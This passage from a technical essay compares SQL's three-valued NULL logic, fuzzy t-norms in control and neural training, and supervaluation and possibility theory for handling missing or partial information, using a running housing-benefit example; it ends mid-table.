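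Wang (2023), in *No More Nulls!*, points out an oddity in the simplest Boolean version. "NULL = NULL" and "NULL <> NULL" are both false, so "<>" no longer means the same as "not equal". Libkin and Peterfreund also offer a version in which NULL equals itself. With R holding 1 and NULL, and S holding NULL, the three systems compare as follows:

| Query for R minus S | Standard SQL | Comparisons with NULL are false | NULL equals NULL |
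|---|---|---|---|
| NOT IN | nothing | 1 and NULL | 1 |
| NOT EXISTS | 1 and NULL | 1 and NULL | 1 |
| EXCEPT | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three queries agree only in the version where NULL equals itself. But using that version means assuming that the missing number in S belongs to the applicant whose number is missing. If the missing number in S is really 1, the office will list the wrong person.

Adding more truth values would not make SQL more expressive either. Libkin and Peterfreund proved this for any many-valued logic that meets some mild conditions, for example that the order of statements joined by AND or OR doesn't matter. Many of the proposed logics with four, five or six values meet these conditions.

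The theorem guarantees that a programmer can write the right query in either system, but forgetting a check can have different consequences in each. Suppose Vera meets every other condition for the benefit and leaves the question about other grants blank. In standard SQL, "NOT (other_grant = 'yes')" is unknown, so she isn't on the list of people to pay. Under the Boolean rules, the same condition is true, and she gets the money. The check "other_grant IS NOT NULL" would prevent this.

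Libkin and Peterfreund identified a condition that guarantees that switching logics won't change a query's results. Roughly, values that may be NULL must not appear in comparisons under a NOT. Of the 121 queries in TPC-H and TPC-DS, two standard tests of database performance, 120 met the condition. The share may be lower in everyday code, because experienced programmers wrote those queries and tend to avoid the problems that nulls cause.

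They also ran a ten-question user study, which received 57 responses, 81% from practitioners and 19% from academics. It covered four kinds of question:

- Where both logics gave the same result, participants agreed with it by about ten to one.
- For three queries with different results, they preferred the Boolean result by an average of three to one.
- For three pairs of queries that are equivalent only in Boolean logic, about 60% wanted them to be equivalent.
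- On a foreign key, a constraint that requires a value in one table to appear in another, they split almost evenly between Boolean logic, three-valued logic and "do not know".

Libkin and Peterfreund call the study preliminary. It suggests that many users find the Boolean results more natural, but it didn't cover which mistakes would do the most harm. A programmer may prefer a longer list of applicants without having considered the cost of paying the wrong person.

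### The call to drop NULL

Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026), in *Time to Move on*, go further and argue that query languages should drop NULL as well as the third truth value. They would split each table so that every row records a single fact. The office would have separate tables for applicants, ages and household types. If Vera left her household blank, she would have no row in the household table.

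Critics often object that queries would have to keep joining these small tables, which could be slow and tedious. Aref and two colleagues reply that the database can still store the data as one wide table, even with nulls, as long as users of the query language never see them. Users can also define a combined view once and reuse it. As evidence, they cite Rel, a null-free language already in commercial use. All three work for RelationalAI, which develops Rel, so they know how well it works but also have an interest in its success.

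Wang proposes a similar system that keeps most of SQL's syntax. Each row gets a hidden identifier, so it remains even if any of its values are missing. Five blank survey forms would still count as five forms. But Wang also has to add a test called MISSING, because people need a way to find the gaps and fill them.

Removing NULL therefore doesn't supply the missing facts, and a missing row can be as ambiguous as a NULL. Vera may have skipped the question, or it may not have applied to her. If the office lists everyone without a "lives alone" entry as living with someone, it is making the closed world assumption again.

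There are also reasons to keep SQL's three-valued logic. Toussaint and colleagues cite research that found it to be "the most rational choice" among logics that do not hamper query evaluation. Decades of software depend on its rules, and one survey participant warned that changes could cause "horrendous version control issues". Libkin and Peterfreund acknowledge this problem and propose offering Boolean logic alongside the standard rather than replacing it.

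### What an assistant can learn from SQL

Suppose the housing office writes its benefit rule as an SQL query. For Vera's original form, SQL correctly evaluates the rule as unknown and leaves her off the list of approvals. If the office then puts NOT in front of the whole rule to list the refusals, she is missing from that list too. The logic has three values, but a WHERE clause can only keep a row or drop it. An assistant needs a third outcome, such as asking a question, which the system that Erwin and colleagues built does when the result is "Maybe".

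The survey also gives an assistant's designers a reason to record why each answer is missing, since people interpret an unexplained blank in different ways.

The expressiveness theorem applies less well to a language model that reads free text. A database records which fields are NULL, so a programmer can replace the third truth value with explicit checks. If Vera writes a letter instead, the model has to judge whether the letter answers the household question. It may record "lives alone" when the letter only mentions that her husband is away, and then neither a three-valued nor a Boolean query will show that the answer is missing.

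The need to support old queries is a strong reason to keep SQL's rules, but it doesn't apply to a new assistant, whose designers can use one rule for "unknown" throughout.

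## How degrees of truth are combined

An inspector can know a house thoroughly and still be unable to classify it as "in poor repair" or not. "Unknown" doesn't fit this case the way it fits an answer that somebody left blank. Fuzzy logic instead gives the statement "the house is in poor repair" a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The housing office's rule joins several conditions, so the assistant needs a way to combine their degrees of truth.

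The degrees come from fuzzy sets, which things can belong to partly. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, define a fuzzy set by its membership function, which assigns every object a number from 0 to 1. Common shapes for the function are triangles, trapezoids and bell curves. Suppose the office counts defects, and its function for "in poor repair" stays at 0 up to 10 defects, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 30. A house with 24 defects then has a degree of (24 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.7, and one more defect raises it to 0.75.

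Suppose the office also considers whether a home is badly heated, and this house scores 0.6. How true is it that the house is in poor repair and badly heated?

### The conditions on "and"

Fuzzy logic has many answers, and each comes from a function called a t-norm. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, list four conditions that a t-norm T must meet:

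- The order of the two statements doesn't matter: T(a, b) = T(b, a).
- With three or more statements, the grouping doesn't matter either.
- Raising one of the inputs never lowers the result.
- Adding a wholly true statement changes nothing: T(1, a) = a.

These conditions reproduce the classical table when each input is 0 or 1. They also prevent the result from exceeding either input. Raising b to 1 can't lower T(a, b), and T(a, 1) is a, so T(a, b) is never more than a. By the same reasoning, it is never more than b. For degrees of 0.7 and 0.6, the conditions allow any result from 0 to 0.6.

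Each t-norm has a matching "or", which treats "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)", with 1 − a as the degree of "not A". It also has a matching "if". The degree of "if A then B" is the largest number that, when the t-norm combines it with the degree of A, gives no more than the degree of B. Three t-norms dominate the literature:

| | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | min(a, b) | a × b | max(0, a + b − 1) |
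| A or B | max(a, b) | a + b − a × b | min(1, a + b) |
| if A then B, where a is greater than b | b | b / a | 1 − a + b |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 or 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 1 |
| if 0.7 then 0.6 | 0.6 | about 0.86 | 0.9 |
| ten conditions at 0.9, joined by "and" | 0.9 | about 0.35 | 0 |

If B is at least as true as A, "if A then B" is wholly true in all three systems. In the system based on the minimum, the value drops suddenly once A is even slightly truer than B. "If 0.6 then 0.6" has the value 1, but "if 0.61 then 0.6" has the value 0.6. The office can therefore still treat two nearly identical houses very differently, which the logic was meant to prevent.

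We can also define "if A then B" as "not A, or B", as Kleene did. If A has degree 0.7 and B has degree 0.6, this gives 0.6 with the maximum as "or", 0.72 with the product system's "or", and 0.9 with Łukasiewicz's. Of the three systems, only Łukasiewicz's has the same "if" under both definitions.

### What each choice assumes

With the minimum, the combined degree is that of the least true condition. A house that scores 0.6 for repair and 0.6 for heating gets the same result as one that scores 0.6 for repair and 1 for heating. That is reasonable for a safety checklist, where a good item can't make up for a bad one, but odd for a benefit that is supposed to reflect overall need. The minimum is also the only t-norm for which "A and A" always has the same degree as A.

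With the product, every condition can reduce the total. According to *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025), the product operators coincide with probability when all the events are independent. Damp and poor heating are not independent, since a cold house is more likely to be damp, so the office may count the same problem twice if it multiplies the two degrees.

Łukasiewicz's "and" adds up how far each degree falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1, stopping at 0. Degrees of 0.7 and 0.6 fall short by 0.3 and 0.4, so the result is 0.3. Ten conditions at 0.9 each fall short by 0.1, so the result is 0. This makes sense if the office has a fixed tolerance that small departures from the rule can exhaust. It also makes "A and A" wholly false when A is half-true, as Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2025) point out, though "A or not A" always has the value 1. Their paper,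 *Complexity of Abduction in Łukasiewicz Logic*, also shows that the minimum and maximum can be defined within Łukasiewicz's system. For example, "if (if A then B) then B" takes the larger of the two degrees, so for 0.7 and 0.6 it gives 0.7. A designer can therefore use Łukasiewicz's "and" in one place and the minimum in another.

The choice also affects how the office may word its rules. If it splits "in poor repair" into separate conditions for roof, walls and windows, and a house scores 0.7 on each, the minimum still gives 0.7. The product gives about 0.34 and Łukasiewicz's "and" gives 0.1, so with either of these, splitting the condition just to make the rule clearer would lower the house's score.

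If the degrees 0.7 and 0.6 are read as probabilities, the minimum and Łukasiewicz's "and" also give the highest and lowest possible probability that both statements are true. Here, however, the degrees describe how true the statements are of a house the inspector has already seen.

### Where membership numbers come from

Some degrees of truth can be measured. Inoue and Kozhemiachenko use a lift's load as a share of its maximum capacity, so a lift at a quarter of its capacity is "loaded" to degree 0.25. The degree for "in poor repair" requires judgment, because the office chose the limits of 10 and 30 defects itself, and 8 and 35 might have served just as well.

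The computer scientist Charles Elkan discussed this problem in the 1994 debate over his article *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*. He suggested that the degree to which 1.80 m is tall might be the probability that people would call a man of that height tall, given no other information about him. The office could then survey its inspectors, and if 70% of them would describe a house with 24 defects as "in poor repair", the degree would be 0.7. On this reading, however, the degree of truth is a probability, although it concerns how people use a word and not a hidden fact about the house.

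Christian Freksa, who defended fuzzy logic in one of the replies to Elkan, thought that Zadeh had chosen numbers largely for formal reasons. He saw little justification for exact grades for human concepts, for which an ordering may be enough. The minimum and maximum need only an ordering, since they pick one of their inputs. The product and Łukasiewicz's operators also depend on how far apart the numbers are, so whoever supplies the numbers has to get more than their order right.

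Vadiee and Jamshidi, two control engineers who also replied, called the subjectivity "a blessing rather than a curse". They argued that if the same expert supplies the membership functions and the rules, the two will fit each other. An expert who uses "cold" for anything below 20 degrees will prescribe less heating for "cold". This argument works for a machine that reproduces one person's skill, but it is weaker for the housing office, where applicants can fairly ask why 30 defects count as wholly poor repair.

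### A heating controller, step by step

Fuzzy logic has been most successful in control engineering. Researchers demonstrated the first fuzzy controllers in the 1970s, and by the early 1990s manufacturers were using them in systems such as the image stabiliser in Matsushita's camcorders and the automatic transmission of the 1994 Honda Accord.

Suppose a heater in Vera's flat has a fuzzy controller. A sensor reports 17 °C, and the temperature is falling by 0.8 degrees an hour.

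The controller first turns these readings into degrees of membership, a step called fuzzification. "Cold" is 1 at 16 °C and 0 at 20 °C, and "comfortable" is the reverse, so the room counts as "cold" to degree 0.75 and "comfortable" to degree 0.25. "Falling" is 1 at a drop of 2 °C an hour and 0 when the temperature is constant, and "steady" is the reverse, so the temperature counts as "falling" to degree 0.4 and "steady" to degree 0.6.

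Next, the controller applies all its rules at once. Each joins two conditions with "and", here the minimum, and recommends a heater setting.

| If the room is | Degree | Heater setting |
|---|---|---|
| cold and the temperature is falling | min(0.75, 0.4) = 0.4 | 100% |
| cold and the temperature is steady | min(0.75, 0.6) = 0.6 | 70% |
| comfortable and the temperature is falling | min(0.25, 0.4) = 0.25 | 40% |
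| comfortable and the temperature is steady | min(0.25, 0.6) = 0.25 | 20% |

Finally, it averages the settings, weighted by these degrees: (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 20) / 1.5, or about 65%. Takagi and Sugeno published this blending method in 1985. In other controllers, the rules have fuzzy conclusions such as "heat strongly", and an extra step, defuzzification, turns the combined result into a single number. Dyoub and Lisi name several ways to do this, including taking the centre of gravity of the resulting shape.

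If the room cools by another tenth of a degree, the heater goes from 64.7% to 65.9%. With the temperature changing only slowly, a controller with a sharp boundary between "comfortable" and "cold" would instead raise the heater from 20% to 70% as soon as the room fell below 18 °C.

The result also depends on the t-norm. With the product in place of the minimum, the same readings give about 69%, and with Łukasiewicz's "and" they give 79%. No law of logic determines which is right, so an engineer would test the heater, see whether the room overshoots, and adjust the settings.

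### Why fuzzy controllers work

Elkan argued that this kind of adjustment, not fuzzy logic, explains the success. He found that almost all fuzzy controllers in use shared five features. They had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. No rule used another rule's conclusion as a premise. The rules connected sensor readings directly with control settings, without a causal model of the machine. Engineers or learning algorithms had tuned the numbers. The controllers also used fuzzy operators.

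Elkan thought only the first four mattered, because they let an engineer find which part of a controller to change when it performs badly. If Vera's room overshoots whenever it is cold and its temperature is steady, an engineer can lower the 70% in the second rule with little effect on how the heater behaves in a warm room. In a system with thousands of chained rules, such a change could alter conclusions many steps away. Elkan also thought that other rule-based methods with tunable numbers would do equally well, and that tuning could compensate for an arbitrary choice of fuzzy operators.

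Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center replied that Elkan had reversed cause and effect. He argued that fuzzy controllers need few rules because each fuzzy condition covers a wide range of readings and the controller interpolates between them. He also denied that all fuzzy controllers were shallow, citing a helicopter controller by Sugeno's group in which the results of one level of control feed into the next.

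Abe Mamdani, who had built some of the first fuzzy controllers, compared them with the standard PID controller, which reacts to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Changing one setting of a PID controller alters its response across the whole operating range, whereas an engineer can adjust a fuzzy controller for one region of that range at a time. But Mamdani didn't think the success of fuzzy controllers proved anything about fuzzy logic as a theory, any more than computer chips prove Boole was right about human thought.

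Other defenders conceded more. Zadeh wrote that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, as a system of logic, plays "a very minor role in fuzzy control". Klir and Yuan described most simple fuzzy controllers as function approximators, and noted that they can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Elkan answered that polynomials and neural networks can do this too, and that the number of rules a fuzzy controller needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With five labels for each input, ranging for example from "very cold" to "very hot", two inputs need 25 rules and six need 15,625.

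By the end of the debate, the two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. Elkan accepted that interpolation, which depends on membership functions, was an important advantage of fuzzy control. The choice of truth tables for "and" and "or" matters much less, as the heating example shows, since an engineer can swap one t-norm for another and then retune the controller. The success of fuzzy controllers is therefore good evidence for gradual categories but weak evidence for any particular way of combining degrees.

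### The search for fuzzy expert systems

Expert systems were a harder test, because they draw on a large body of explicit knowledge for tasks such as diagnosis or scheduling. Elkan searched two databases covering more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988. Judging by the abstracts, he found no report of an expert system in use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. Of 16 deployed systems presented at a 1993 conference on applied AI, three used fuzzy logic in some way, but none used its operators to reason about uncertainty.

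Several of his critics offered counterexamples, and Elkan looked up the publications behind them.

| Example | Offered by | What Elkan found |
|---|---|---|
| Cadiag-2, medical diagnosis | Dubois, Prade and Smets; Zadeh | In clinical trials |
| Taiger | Dubois, Prade and Smets | No claim that anyone had deployed it |
| RUM | Dubois, Prade and Smets | A development environment; the only published application was a prototype |
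| OPAL, factory scheduling | Dubois, Prade and Smets | "Under development" |
| Milord | Dubois, Prade and Smets | A tool for building systems; newer versions used a finite number of truth values |
| FRIL | Zadeh | A programming language |
| Yamaichi Securities fund | Zadeh | Only tested |
| Share trading in Tokyo | Vadiee and Jamshidi | The only source was their own unpublished course notes |
| Choosing oil recovery methods | Vadiee and Jamshidi | Built with software not founded on fuzzy logic |

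Zadeh also cited conference papers on acupuncture and road maintenance, which Elkan couldn't obtain. Vadiee and Jamshidi objected that companies kept most real applications secret, and a search of abstracts would miss those. So Elkan didn't prove that no fuzzy expert systems were in use in 1994. Still, the field's leading advocates had good reason to name their best examples, and hardly any of these proved to be valid.

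Part of the explanation may be that combination rules matter less than the knowledge in a system's rules. The computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran recalled an experiment with Mycin, a medical expert system that attached numerical certainty factors to its rules. When researchers made these numbers much coarser, Mycin solved its test cases as well as before, because the rules pointed clearly to the right diagnosis.

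More recent work does chain fuzzy rules. Dyoub and Lisi propose a system for ethical decisions in which one set of rules calculates a level of risk and another uses that level to choose an action. Experts write the rules by hand. To make this safer, Dyoub and Lisi translate the rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a type of graph, and check it for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. These checks would catch a rule that nothing can trigger, but they would not detect that a risk of 0.6 should have been 0.4.

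### Turning rules into a training signal

Fuzzy operators are also used to train neural networks. A network learns by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates how a small change in each output would affect a penalty, called the loss, and adjusts the network to reduce it. Classical truth values don't work for this because they jump between 0 and 1. The results of fuzzy operators mostly change gradually, so a programmer can write a rule, calculate how true it is of the network's outputs, and use the shortfall from 1 as a loss. The network can then learn from unlabelled examples.

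The choice of t-norm determines which outputs training corrects. Suppose A is true to degree 0.7 and B to degree 0.6. Under the minimum, raising B by 0.01 raises the degree of "A and B" by 0.01, and raising A has no effect, so only B receives a gradient. Under the product, raising B by 0.01 adds 0.007 and raising A by the same amount adds 0.006, so both receive gradients.

Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a network that describes a picture with two objects. A rule says that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The network assigns fairly high values to the first object being a chair and the second being part of it, but its outputs don't make clear what the second object is. The table uses "not A, or B" as the conditional and shows how much a small increase in each output would change the rule's degree of truth.

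| Network's output | Degree | Effect with minimum and maximum | Effect with product operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first object is a chair | 0.9 | 0 | −0.43 |
| The second is part of the first | 0.95 | 0 | −0.41 |
| The second is a cushion | 0.5 | 1 | +0.77 |
| The second is an armrest | 0.1 | 0 | +0.43 |

With minimum and maximum, training pushes only "cushion" upwards. That correction is sensible here, but if the object is really an armrest, the rule does nothing to raise "armrest". The product spreads the correction across all four outputs. This lowers "chair" and "part of", because a network can satisfy an "if" rule by giving its premise a lower degree of truth, even when the premise was right.

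Łukasiewicz's "and" has a different weakness. Ten conditions at 0.85 give 0, and they still give 0 if one improves slightly, so none receives a gradient. The product's gradient can also become very small. With ten conditions at 0.5, raising one by 0.01 adds only about 0.00002 to the result. Taking the logarithm solves this by turning the product into a sum in which the lowest values have the largest gradients. Van Krieken's later thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), rates this "log-product" as the most effective way to express that a rule holds for every object.

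The 2020 analysis by van Krieken and colleagues, published in a journal in 2022, is an early landmark in this field. They concluded that many fuzzy operators, including some of the best known, were "highly unsuitable" for training. They also found a strong imbalance between the corrections to a rule's premise and to its conclusion, and designed a new family of conditionals to reduce it. In their experiments with partly labelled data, the largest improvements came from mixing operators that don't belong together, although such mixtures no longer obey the usual laws of logic. The operators are then used because they produce useful gradients, and it matters little whether they describe partial truth correctly.

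Researchers still use the standard operators. *NASP-T* (2025) applies Łukasiewicz's "if" to a program that classifies aviation safety reports. One rule, with a weight of 0.85, is that an engine failure leads to an emergency landing. If the network gives 0.8 to "engine failure" and 0.3 to "emergency landing", the conclusion is 0.5 lower than the premise, and the weighted penalty is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. There is no penalty if the conclusion scores at least as high as the premise.

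But the numbers in this formula are the network's probabilities. A report either describes an engine failure or doesn't, and 0.8 is the network's confidence that it does. The penalty treats this degree of belief as a degree of truth. If both outputs are 0.5, Łukasiewicz's rule is fully satisfied, even though those probabilities allow a substantial chance of an engine failure without an emergency landing.

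### Fuzzy and probabilistic training compared

A probabilistic loss treats every output as either true or false and measures how likely the network's outputs are to satisfy the rule. The best-known version, semantic loss, lists all combinations of true and false that obey the rule, adds up their probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the total. If a premise and a conclusion are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the forbidden combination of a true premise and a false conclusion has a probability of 0.25. The rule therefore holds with a probability of 0.75, which leaves a loss above zero for training to reduce.

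*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) describes the trade-off between fuzzy and probabilistic logic. Fuzzy logic assumes a vague world and offers many t-norms to choose from, while probabilistic logic assumes a crisp world and has one standard theory. Probabilistic logic takes more computation because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of outputs. Twenty yes-or-no outputs have more than a million combinations.

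Some systems combine fuzzy logic with probability. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) contrasts Logic Tensor Networks, which calculate a single fuzzy value for each rule, with NeuPSL, which spreads probability over many possible assignments of fuzzy values.

Van Krieken's thesis called for a proper experimental comparison of such methods. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues built software that lets a researcher exchange one logic for another without changing the rest of the system. They used it to compare fuzzy and probabilistic logics on well-known benchmarks. They also compared rules in the training loss, which a trained network can still break, with rules built into the system's structure, which its answers always obey.

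A fuzzy loss can give a network the wrong training signal when nothing in the problem is vague, as in Sudoku, where a square either contains a 5 or doesn't. Under Łukasiewicz's operators, if two squares each contain a 5 to degree 0.5, then "at least one contains a 5" and "they don't both contain a 5" are both fully true. The network can therefore satisfy both rules without its output showing which square has the 5. Under a probabilistic loss that treats the outputs as independent, the same values, read as probabilities, break one of the two rules half the time.

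Even the probabilistic approach may add little to a network's accuracy. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tests semantic loss on several tasks, using logical rules written by language models. It measures the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Where the language model had written a correct formula, semantic loss changed the average F1 by between 0 and 0.02. The gains were larger on heavily constrained tasks, at 0.11 to 0.15 on Sudoku and up to 0.08 on a multiplication task. The trained networks still broke many rules. On Sudoku, their answers scored only 0.23 to 0.42 for consistency with the rules, where 1 is perfect. The F1 gains are relative to training without semantic loss, so they don't show how a fuzzy loss would have done.

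Fuzzy operators look stronger where the scores really are matters of degree. A search engine that represents texts as lists of numbers can measure how similar a document is to a query, but has no built-in way to handle "and" or "not". Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, add fuzzy operators to such systems without further training. They report that ranking quality improved by up to 81% on QUEST, a set of searches with several conditions, and by up to 70% on an image-search test. On a system already trained for logical queries, the average gain was 19%. However, their method also adjusts each score according to how the conditions affect one another in context, whereas a plain t-norm uses only the separate scores.

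## Why truth tables cannot compute uncertainty

In 1994, Christopher de Silva and Yianni Attikiouzel replied to Elkan's article on fuzzy logic with an example. John Doe's plane has crashed in a remote place, and nobody knows whether anyone survived, so a programmer gives "John Doe is alive" the value 0.5. Fuzzy negation subtracts this from 1, so "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5. If fuzzy "and" takes the smaller of the two values, "John Doe is both dead and alive" gets 0.5 too, although it can't be true.

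De Silva and Attikiouzel imagined putting the three statements to two respondents. One uses fuzzy logic and finds each statement half-true. The other answers "I don't know" to the first two and calls the third impossible.

They admitted to "an element of caricature", and a fuzzy logician can object to the first step because "alive" isn't vague here. The 0.5 is the searchers' degree of belief, whereas Zadeh meant his tables for degrees of truth. But programmers also put degrees of belief into truth tables, as *NASP-T* does with its network's probabilities, and the crash example shows how that can go wrong.

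### Why a different table would not help

Suppose a fixed function f computes a machine's degree of belief in "p and q" from its degrees of belief in p and in q alone.

Suppose the belief in "he is alive" is 0.5, and a function f computes the belief in "A and B" from the beliefs in A and in B. "He is alive and he is alive" means the same as "he is alive", so f(0.5, 0.5) must be 0.5. The belief in "he is dead" is also 0.5, so f must return 0.5 for "he is alive and he is dead" too, when the right answer is 0.

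No choice of f gets both cases right:

| | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alive and alive | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| alive and dead | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The same problem arises at values other than 0.5. Suppose the housing office's assistant has a belief of 0.7 that Vera lives alone and 0.3 that she doesn't. These can't both be true, so f(0.7, 0.3) has to be 0. Suppose it also has a belief of 0.3 that she lives alone and keeps a cat. Adding "she lives alone" to that statement doesn't change its meaning, so f(0.7, 0.3) also has to be 0.3.

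Didier Dubois and Henri Prade had published a general result of this kind in 1988, which Elkan quotes. It concerns a finite Boolean algebra of propositions, meaning a finite set of statements that obey all the laws of classical logic, with equivalent statements counted as one. If the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts, through a continuous function for each connective, then every statement has the value 0 or 1, and intermediate degrees of belief are impossible.

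The proof is short if we also assume, as for every t-norm, that raising an input never lowers the result of "and". Take any statement and its negation, and call the lower of their two values a and the higher b. Joining a statement to itself with "and" leaves its value unchanged, so "and" turns a and a into a, and turns a and b into at least a. Joining a statement to its negation with "and" gives a contradiction, which has the value 0, so a is 0. Joining a contradiction to another statement with "or" leaves that statement's value unchanged, so "or" turns 0 and b into b. Joining a statement to its negation with "or" gives a statement that is always true, so b is 1.

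A theory of degrees has to give up one of the assumptions. Probability gives up truth-functionality, while fuzzy logic keeps it but gives up some of the classical laws, including the law of excluded middle, which says that "A or not A" is always true. Fuzzy logicians such as Esteva, Flaminio and Godo (2019) distinguish the two in the same way.

In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, Dubois and Prade (1994) examined an almost truth-functional calculus, which keeps most of the truth tables but makes a few exceptions, and found that it could express too little.

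### What two probabilities leave open

Suppose that 70 of every 100 applicants live alone and 60 are over 65. The number who live alone and are over 65 depends on how much the two groups overlap.

| Relationship between the groups | Both, out of 100 | Fuzzy "and" with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone over 65 lives alone | 60 | Minimum |
| Age has no bearing on living alone | 42 | Product |
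| Everyone aged 65 or under lives alone | 30 | Łukasiewicz |

The overlap is at most 60 people, the size of the smaller group, and at least 30, because 70 and 60 add up to 130 and there are only 100 applicants. In general, the probability of "A and B" lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b), where a and b are the probabilities of A and B. The lower limit is the Łukasiewicz t-norm, and the upper limit is the minimum t-norm.

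An assistant that uses any of the three t-norms on probabilities therefore assumes something about how the facts are connected. Gaines (1978), in *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics*, points out that the minimum and the product rest on opposite assumptions. The minimum is exact when one statement implies the other, and the product is exact when the two are independent. A benefit rule may contain pairs of both kinds, and then no single t-norm suits the whole rule.

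Gaines also built a common foundation for the two theories. Among other things, it requires that the values of "A and B" and "A or B" have the same sum as the values of A and B, and that "not A" has the value 1 − a when A has the value a. Adding the law of excluded middle produces ordinary probability. Adding truth-functionality instead produces Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic with the minimum as "and". Adding both leaves only the values 0 and 1, because the value of "A and not A" must then be 0 and also the smaller of a and 1 − a.

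Elkan also gave an example of a fixed rule failing, but it is less convincing. In his example, a watermelon is by definition red inside and green outside. The evidence that a certain melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The minimum rule gives "watermelon" a strength of 0.5. Elkan thought the result should be higher, because the two observations support each other.

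Dubois, Prade and their colleague Philippe Smets correctly replied that probability would not allow this either, since "A and B" can never be more probable than A. If a green rind makes red flesh more likely, the 0.5 for red flesh should rise before anyone combines it with the 0.8. Elkan answered that such background knowledge may be impossible to spell out or take too much work. That fairly describes the difficulty of building expert systems, but it doesn't justify giving a conjunction more support than one of its parts.

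Truth tables can still calculate limits that are sure to contain the true probability. If the assistant calculates the lower limit with Łukasiewicz's "and" and the upper limit with the minimum, it finds that "John Doe is alive and dead" has a probability between 0 and 0.5. This range is correct but much wider than necessary, since the probability is 0. For ten conditions that each have a probability of 0.9, the limits are 0 and 0.9, so the office learns very little about whether an applicant meets all ten.

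### A needless question about marriage

Kleene's "unknown" corresponds to the widest range, from 0 to 1, and his tables have the same weakness. Their definite answers are safe, but they sometimes return "unknown" when the available facts determine the answer.

Suppose that one clause of the office's rules grants a heating payment to married applicants over 65, and another clause, added years later, grants it to unmarried applicants over 65:

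(married AND over 65) OR (NOT married AND over 65)

Vera is 70 and hasn't said whether she is married. One clause of the formula requires her to be married and the other requires her to be unmarried, but she meets the age condition in both, so she is due the payment either way. In the truth tables, however, "unknown and true" is unknown, so each clause is unknown, and "unknown or unknown" is also unknown. The assistant therefore calls Vera to ask whether she is married. The "Maybe" system that Erwin and colleagues built uses the same tables and would ask the same question if given this formula.

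Dubois and Prade (2018), in *A Crash Course on Generalized Possibilistic Logic*, argue that the error arises because the third value describes what someone knows. Kleene's tables make "A or B" true only when A is known to be true or B is known to be true. Nobody knows whether Vera is married, so the tables can't return "true" for "married or not married", even though everyone knows that one of the two holds.

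The same limitation affects facts that the office does have. A neighbour reports that Vera shares her home with her husband or a lodger, but isn't sure which. The office now knows that she doesn't live alone. In a Kleene file, "lives with her husband" and "lives with a lodger" are both unknown, so "one or the other" is unknown too. The file has entries only for the separate statements, so the neighbour's information is lost.

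More truth values would record finer distinctions. *Do We Need Many-Valued Logics for Incomplete Information?* derives six from the possible levels of partial knowledge about a statement. But *On degrees of truth, partial ignorance and contradiction* argues that ignorance isn't a truth value and that no truth-functional method can process it.

### Checking every completion

The repair is to check every completion of the whole rule, instead of one connective at a time. Vera's file has two completions:

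| Completion | Clause for married applicants | Clause for unmarried applicants | Payment due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | true | false | yes |
| Not married | false | true | yes |

Both completions give "yes", so the assistant can pay her without ringing. If the completions gave different answers, it would have a reason to ask. It can also store the neighbour's report by ruling out every completion in which neither the husband nor a lodger lives with Vera.

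Philosophers call this method supervaluation, a term that Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1966. A statement is "supertrue" if it is true under every completion. Database researchers call a row a certain answer if it belongs in the result whatever the missing values are. Vera is a certain answer to a search for people who "are married or are not married", but standard SQL leaves her out.

Supervaluation isn't truth-functional. "She is married" and "she has a lodger" may both be unknown, and joining them with "or" gives another unknown. "She is married" and "she is not married" are also both unknown, but joining them with "or" gives a true statement. The result therefore depends on what the two statements say, while a truth table uses only their truth values.

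Checking all completions can take a long time. With n blank yes-or-no questions, there are up to 2ⁿ completions, so 20 blanks allow up to 1,048,576 and 40 allow up to about 1.1 trillion. Missing numbers increase the count faster, since five missing ages with a hundred possible values each allow ten billion combinations. Software can often avoid listing them all, but deciding whether a formula is true under every completion is coNP-complete. A method that was fast for every formula would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Evaluating a formula with Kleene's tables takes only one pass through it.

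The office can keep most of that speed by running Kleene's tables first, since their definite answers are always right. An "unknown" is also right if no unanswered question occurs more than once in the formula and the answers don't constrain one another, because each unknown part can then turn out either way regardless of the others. Each condition occurs only once in the repair-benefit rule, so Kleene's tables give the right answer. Marriage occurs twice in the heating rule, so an "unknown" needs a second check, which in Vera's case involves two completions.

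### Possibility theory

Checking completions can show whether a statement is certain, impossible or still open. Possibility theory adds degrees by ranking the completions by plausibility. Zadeh proposed it in 1978, after the economist George Shackle had developed a similar idea based on degrees of surprise.

Each state of affairs gets a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely plausible), and at least one must get 1. Suppose a letter from Vera mentions nobody else in her home. The office considers only three options, giving 1 to her living alone, 0.7 to her living with her husband and 0.3 to her living with a lodger.

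The possibility of a statement is the highest number assigned to any state in which the statement is true. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. Necessity measures how certain the statement is.

| Statement | Possibility | Necessity |
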